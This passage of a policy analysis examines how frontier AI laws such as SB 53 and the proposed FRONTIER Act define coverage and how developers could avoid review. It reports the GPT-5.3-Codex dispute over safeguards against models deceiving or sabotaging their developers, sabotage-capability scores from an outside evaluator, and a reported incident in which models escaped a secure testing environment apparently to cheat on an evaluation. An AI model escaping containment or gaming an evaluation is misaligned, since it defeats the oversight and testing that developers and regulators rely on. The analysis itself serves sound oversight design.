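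Calling a model "experimental" would be a weaker excuse under the state laws now in force, because the company would have to argue that it released the model to the public mainly to evaluate it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first dispute under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The first public dispute under the law began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

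OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, says GPT-5.3-Codex was the first release the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model at that level could remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out the ability and applied the "High" level as a precaution.

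The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said this rating triggered another requirement. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a highly capable model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and the group said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before release (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when a high cybersecurity rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI had already conceded in the safety report that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the rating alone triggers the safeguards when a company uses a model internally. It promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework.

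OpenAI had tested the model and published the results. Its narrow reading concerned one requirement in a plan it had written itself. Unlike Uber, it did not claim that its product fell outside the law.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as safety policy, because a model that can break into computers but soon loses track of its task is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. OpenAI also disclosed its reading publicly in the safety report. But it is less convincing as an interpretation of the text, because OpenAI accepts that the wording could suggest the opposite. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might take the same approach to a safety framework.

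Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its internal safety group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's own report also contains some contrary evidence. OpenAI wrote that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave it 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model. But Apollo's tasks were short, and Apollo found low rates of deception. None of this proves that the model could have sustained a hidden campaign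 inside OpenAI.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI assumed the higher level because it could not rule it out. But for autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it treated the lack of evidence as enough to avoid the safeguard requirement. To be consistent, it would have applied the safeguards until better tests existed.

As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but checked the models' activity only afterwards. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment could require. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that it had complied anyway.

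OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. The company wrote that it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning or adopted it when the model reached the threshold. Earlier drafts of the framework, or records of the safety group's discussions before the release, could show which.

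In February 2026 the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and any official outcome since then is unconfirmed.

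## Drafting frontier AI oversight that is harder to avoid

OpenAI and the Midas Project could argue about when safeguards applied because SB 53 lets each developer write the plan it must follow. Lawmakers and companies have since proposed ways to reduce that discretion. Most would change how closely someone checks developers the law already covers, but few would change who decides whether a developer is covered. That decision was the weak point in the federal inventories, California's survey and New York City's hiring law.

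### The main proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when releasing it and to report safety incidents. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and report on risks from internal use. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

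The Act would also override state laws on the same subjects, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. But overriding state laws would also make a gap in the federal definition harder to repair, because states might be unable to cover developers that Congress missed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The preemption in H.R. 9925 is narrower and covers three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

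Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in whom it covers.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Company size for the main duties | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
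| Outside evaluation of risk | Licensed verifier, for very large developers only | Independent evaluator for every covered developer |
| Internal use | Risk summaries every three months | Six-monthly risk reports include substantially riskier internal models |
| Changing the coverage criteria | Agency may raise the thresholds but not lower them | Agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill for Congress, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, which would have to petition a federal court to block a dangerous model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never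 set standards for them. In a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the preemption wording.

Two other federal proposals differ in scope. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release for developers above a compute threshold (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill whose text was not yet public. Cruz said it concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. If it covers only those, it would leave out cyberattacks, which the FRONTIER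 Act covers.

### One model family, counted three ways

Suppose a parent company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its affiliate trains that model further with another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 10^24 FLOP to distill the result into a small model. The method of counting compute determines which of the three models reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| How the law counts | Base model | Further-trained model | Small distilled model |
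|---|---|---|---|
| Each training run separately | Not covered (8 × 10^25) | Not covered (4 × 10^25) | Not covered (10^24) |
| All training of a model together | Not covered (8 × 10^25) | Covered (1.2 × 10^26) | Not covered (10^24) |
| Together, with a clause for derived models | Not covered (8 × 10^25) | Covered (1.2 × 10^26) | Covered, because it derives from a covered model |

If a law counted each training run separately, any developer could avoid it by pausing halfway through training. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act already prevent this by counting later training as part of the original run.

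But they may not make anyone responsible for the further-trained model. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The parent used 8 × 10^25 and the affiliate about 4 × 10^25, so the laws cover the model but arguably neither company. The FRONTIER Act's wording is close to Illinois's and could support the same argument. The Act combines affiliates' revenue and spending, but not their computation.

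A drafter could close this gap by counting affiliates' computation as the developer's own. Ball's draft statute, which uses monthly users as one of its thresholds, offers a model for the wording. It counts users across "substantially similar offerings" and includes those of affiliates under common control, so a company could not stay below the threshold by selling one assistant under several names.

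The definition of an affiliate also needs care. The FRONTIER Act describes control "through an intermediary" and omits the usual reference to direct control. Read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court would probably treat that as a drafting mistake, but correcting the sentence now would be easier.

Once the law counts affiliates' computation together, the obvious way for a developer to avoid it is to hire an unrelated company for the second stage of training. Legislators could prevent this by counting all the computation used to train a model, whoever performed it, and giving the duties to whoever releases the result. That would cover both a startup that removes a large open model's safeguards and a hospital that adapts the model to its medical notes. A lighter duty for small modifications, such as stating whether the change affected the safeguards,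 would spare the hospital most of the burden.

The EU's approach gives a clearer answer in this case. The base model is already above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The affiliate's training uses half as much compute as the original training, and using more than one-third normally makes a company the legal provider of the modified model. Both companies would therefore have duties.

### Distilled models

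The distilled model is the hardest of the three to cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that New York's law covered distilled models until the March 2026 amendments adopted California's language.

A derived-model clause could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's, for a total here of 1.21 × 10^26. But this would cover every model distilled from a frontier model, including one that only suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. A narrower clause could cover a distilled model only if it keeps a set share of the larger model's ability on tests of dangerous skills, such as finding security flaws. This would exempt more harmless models, but somebody would have to run the tests, and a developer that tested carelessly could get a low score and so avoid review.

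Either version would leave gaps. If the affiliate distilled the small model from the base model instead, the clause would not apply, because the base model is below the threshold. The affiliate could then improve the small model separately. An unrelated company could also buy outputs from a covered model through an ordinary customer account and train on them, possibly without the developer's knowledge. In its framework, Anthropic asks governments to create channels for reporting unauthorized distillation, which could help a regulator discover models trained this way.

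### Coverage by default

A law can avoid some arguments about definitions by covering every model above a fairly low threshold by default and letting developers apply to be excluded. The EU already does this in part, since a developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early draft of the California bill let a developer claim an exemption after determining that its model could not cause massive harm, but the developer had to send its reasoning to a new state office. Legislators later removed the exemption, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

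The federal inventories show that a presumption of coverage can fail when agencies are allowed to rebut it for their own systems, as US agencies sometimes did with boilerplate. A frontier law should therefore have an outside body decide whether a model is exempt, and keep the model covered until then. A deadline for the regulator would prevent a slow review from keeping harmless models covered indefinitely.

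The direct cost of applying could be modest. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A $50,000 application would add less than 0.4% to that. Delay could cost much more, especially for a startup that has one product and is running out of money. A developer could still avoid the requirement by training just below the new, lower threshold, but it would have to give up more computation than it would under a threshold of 10^26.

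### Reasons for leaving a model out

A developer that decides it is below every threshold in the FRONTIER Act does not have to tell anyone. The government would publish a list of the large developers that register, but a company missing from the list could be exempt, mistaken about its status or deliberately avoiding registration. The Act requires the regulator to publish the basis for its periodic decisions on whether to raise the thresholds, but it does not require developers to publish their basis for leaving models out.

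A short public notice would make it easier to check a developer's decision that a new model is out of scope. The notice could state which models the new model was built from, roughly how much computation went into it, which clause excludes it, and, if the developer previously treated it as covered, what changed. California's 2026 survey gives some evidence that this works, since most of the published reasons were specific enough for an outsider to judge.

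Developers who are required to give reasons may respond with boilerplate, which is less useful to them if the rule requires facts. The main drawback is confidentiality, because rivals can learn something about a company's methods from an exact compute total. The developer could publish a range, such as 5 to 10 × 10^25, and send the regulator the exact number. Very small developers should not have to file, so the duty also needs a threshold, perhaps a tenth of the main one.

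### Independent screening and evaluator shopping

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be much more independent than anyone who checks frontier developers under the state laws. The government would license them, and would have to revoke a verifier's license if, for example, the verifier failed to identify inadequate safeguards in models it had verified. A verifier would see unredacted records and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over the wording first.

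However, verifiers would examine only companies that already count as very large. Their work might also start late or not at all, because a developer's duty begins no sooner than a year after the new government office first licenses a verifier with room for a client.

The developer would also choose its verifier. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warns in Hashim's article that self-certified evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) compares private testing firms to the credit rating agencies that gave high grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis and were paid by the banks that issued them. Lorica is generally cautious about new AI rules, but he supports independent testing and would prefer something like Underwriters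 Laboratories, which tests consumer products against independent standards.

Licensing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed firm. In its June framework, Anthropic called this "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment is the better protection, since an evaluator can't win business by being lenient. But there may be too few qualified firms to assign, and Anthropic concedes in the same framework that a mature market for evaluation does not yet exist. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. Government staff could evaluate the models instead, although Lorica doubts that agencies can hire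 enough people who understand them.

A regulator needs information from somebody else to screen developers that have declared nothing. Companies that rent out computing power could provide it, because they know which customers ran very large jobs. California could similarly use purchasing contracts to identify which agencies to question. But the computing companies would not always know what a customer was training, and the method would miss a developer that owned its data centers. It would also give the government sensitive commercial information about many companies with no frontier models.

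### Random audits of excluded models

A regulator can check exclusions with less work by auditing a random sample. Suppose developers have declared 60 models below the threshold and auditors examine 12 each year. Each model has a one-in-five chance of being examined that year. If three of the 60 are above the threshold, the auditors have about an even chance of examining at least one of those three in the first year.

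Auditors could rely partly on computing bills. At the speed and price assumed above, the base model with 8 × 10^25 operations needed about 56 million chip-hours and cost $111 million. A developer that declared only a quarter of that computation would have to explain how it spent the other $83 million. It might have spent the money on failed experiments or on serving customers, so auditors would also need training records.

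The penalty determines whether a 20% chance of selection deters developers. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a developer that avoids review would pay at most $200,000 on average. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation can add another $1 million. A developer that released an undeclared frontier model without the required report for 100 days could pay $20 million on average, given the same chance of detection. But the Act's audits cover only large developers' compliance with their own frameworks, so the larger penalty may rarely apply without some way to find undeclared models.

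Random selection makes it harder to predict or influence which models the auditors choose, but it wastes effort on models that are obviously harmless. A regulator could pick half the sample at random and half from models that are close to the threshold or unusually capable for their size. The random half would show how often developers misclassify models, and auditors would be more likely to find a dangerous model in the targeted half. The auditors must also be competent, as New York City's weak checks of hiring audits showed.

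### An override for unusual risk

An override lets a regulator review a model that the ordinary threshold misses, as NEPA's check for extraordinary circumstances does for projects. It is the most direct way to cover a small model with dangerous abilities. The EU Commission can already designate such a model. The early draft of SB 1047 was meant to cover such models through its definition, which included a model below 10^26 FLOP if the developer expected it to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

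The FRONTIER Act has an emergency power that looks similar but serves a different purpose. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Because this power applies only to frontier models, it would not bring the distilled model in the invented case under review, even if officials had good evidence that it could help attack a power grid.

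Most of the argument about overrides concerns stopping models. Under Anthropic's draft, a court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer and users. In Hashim's article, Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Cimino said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but should not be so hard to use that nobody uses it. Mowshowitz thinks officials must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He also takes the possibility of abuse seriously, and the government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June gives developers reason to fear it.

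Drafters could set a lower standard of evidence for an order that only starts a review than for one that stops a model, because it is much less drastic. They might let the regulator require a risk assessment whenever it has reasonable grounds, stated in writing, to think a model is as dangerous as the covered ones, while still requiring court involvement or a short time limit for any order that blocks release. Overrides would still have their main weakness, which is that somebody has to notice the model, and an official who prefers not to act can decide that nothing is unusual. Letting outside researchers petition for a review, and requiring a written answer within 30 days, would make inaction visible. It would also produce some frivolous petitions, probably including a few from competitors.

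### Internal deployment, training and testing

A rule that first applies at release comes too late if a model does harm inside the company or escapes from it. A rule that also covered internal deployment could require a risk assessment before, for example, more than 50 employees use a model or before it gains access to the company's training code. Counting users is easier than judging whether a model is used "extensively", a word the state laws leave undefined. A company could still limit a powerful model to 49 people, so either condition should be enough to require the assessment.

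The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more firmly than California does. A large developer must send summaries of its internal risks every three months unless the regulator agrees to another schedule. A very large developer's verifier must also examine internal use. But a company counts as large only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A laboratory that raised $5 billion and sold nothing would not qualify, however heavily its staff relied on its models. Anthropic's June framework would cover that laboratory, because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

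Even a rule triggered by internal deployment might have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a secure testing environment, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. A company could reasonably say that a model under evaluation is not yet in use.

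In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover this stage. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

The proposal would close a real gap, and OpenAI's experience supports it, but it is also expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Fortune that such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that they might be necessary anyway. That protection would be limited if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500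 million revenue threshold. It would grow if legislators extended the duties to startups, but safety would require that extension if a startup trained an equally dangerous model.

Incident reporting is a less burdensome addition. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the state laws and Anthropic's June framework, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would therefore be more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack, but it may also lead to many trivial reports until the regulator explains what "loss of control" means.

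Lorica supports monitoring and incident reports. He thinks it would be practical in principle to require an evaluation before a developer uses an internal model to build its successor, but he asks who would set the standard and doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the prospect of AI fully automating its own development among the challenges California still has to address. A rule triggered by "building a successor" would have to define that phrase carefully, because engineers already use AI to write much of the code for new models.

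### Thresholds that an agency can change

Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date. When President Biden's 2023 executive order first used 10^26 training operations, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that a definition meant for a handful of systems will soon burden many developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

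Growing efficiency creates the opposite problem. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 with 2.5 × 10^25, well below the threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient designs could make compute thresholds obsolete.

The FRONTIER Act lets its regulator respond only to the first problem. The regulator must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider gains in efficiency, but may only increase them. If it found that dangerous models now needed a quarter of the computation, it would have to ask Congress for a new law. The EU Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general power to adjust who was covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature.

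There are good reasons to limit this power. A regulator that can lower a threshold can impose large costs on companies the legislature did not choose to cover, and one that can raise it will face lobbying from companies just above it. Requiring advance notice, published reasons and a limit on the size of each change would help. For example, the law might let the regulator move the threshold by at most a factor of three each year, in either direction, with 180 days' notice. LawAI recommends naming a capable body to make updates and giving it the necessary information and expertise. It considers compute an excellent first filter and capability tests a promising complement.

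A definition that moves with the leading models can also let older models escape review while they are still dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay "relatively small", and the EU compares a model with the most advanced ones. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help a novice make a biological weapon. By 2029 it may be far behind the frontier but just as able to help. Dropping it is sensible if the purpose is to supervise the few leading companies. To prevent catastrophes, the law should instead compare models with a fixed level of danger, even if 200 of them exceed it. Lighter duties for models that others have already studied would limit the burden.

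### Sacks's objection to a low threshold

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized the threshold in Anthropic's draft the day after the leak. He wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that the threshold of 10^25 operations is about one hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

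Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer identifies the frontier. At the prices assumed above, training a model with that much computation costs $14 million, which many startups could afford. But in Anthropic's June framework, a developer must also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup with $80 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt, however much computation it used. Sacks's objection is serious if the bill drops this second test. If the bill keeps it, ordinary startups would not be covered, though a fair number of large software companies eventually could be.

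Like the states' revenue threshold, this size test leaves out small companies with dangerous models, and the framework would not impose even light duties on them. No single threshold can protect every small developer and cover every dangerous model. Drafters could use a low compute threshold for duties that cost little, such as filing a notice and reporting incidents, and add the size test for expensive ones. The FRONTIER Act has such tiers, but its lowest starts at 10^26 operations.

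### Rules that attach to the developer

If the difficulties come from deciding what counts as one model, the law could regulate companies instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that frontier rules should apply to developers based on characteristics such as their total yearly spending on AI research or on computing power. The duties would then mainly concern how the company works, including its security and how it makes decisions about risk.

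In the invented case, a group that spent enough would be covered as a whole, regardless of which affiliate performed the second stage of training, whether the small model was new, or when the company decided that a model was in use internally. This approach blocks more ways to avoid review than any other single option. No frontier law yet relies on it alone, so the case for it is still theoretical. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, a company's size matters only after it has trained a large enough model.

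The FRONTIER Act's size test improves on the state laws in one respect. The states' revenue threshold would exempt a startup with $20 million in yearly sales from the main duties even if it spent billions on training, but after three such years the startup would exceed the federal bill's limits of $50 million in total revenue and $1 billion in total spending. The bill also recalculates both totals every month instead of once a year.

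Under a spending test, whether a company is covered depends on accounting rather than engineering. The bill counts money "attributable" to developing, training or securing AI, even if the company's accounts treat it as investment. Suppose a company buys $1.4 billion of chips and uses them both to train models and to serve customers. If it attributes 60% of the cost to training, it reports $840 million and stays below the threshold. If it attributes 75%, it reports $1.05 billion and is covered. A large company could also try to avoid the test by financing a laboratory that it does not formally control, as with the orphan subsidiaries McBarnet describes.

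A rule based only on the developer would also impose duties on a bank that spent heavily on customer service software but had no dangerous model, and it would miss a small team that distilled a powerful model cheaply. It therefore works better alongside an override for unusual models than as a replacement for every model-based rule. The developer rule would cover most of the likely sources of dangerous models without disputes over which model was derived from which, and the override would handle the exceptions.

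Each addition that makes a law harder to avoid also makes it harder to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding US state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. Before California's SB 53 passed, for example, legislators removed the independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. AI companies also disagree about legislation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a frontier bill, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and recommended a requirement similar to Illinois's instead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.
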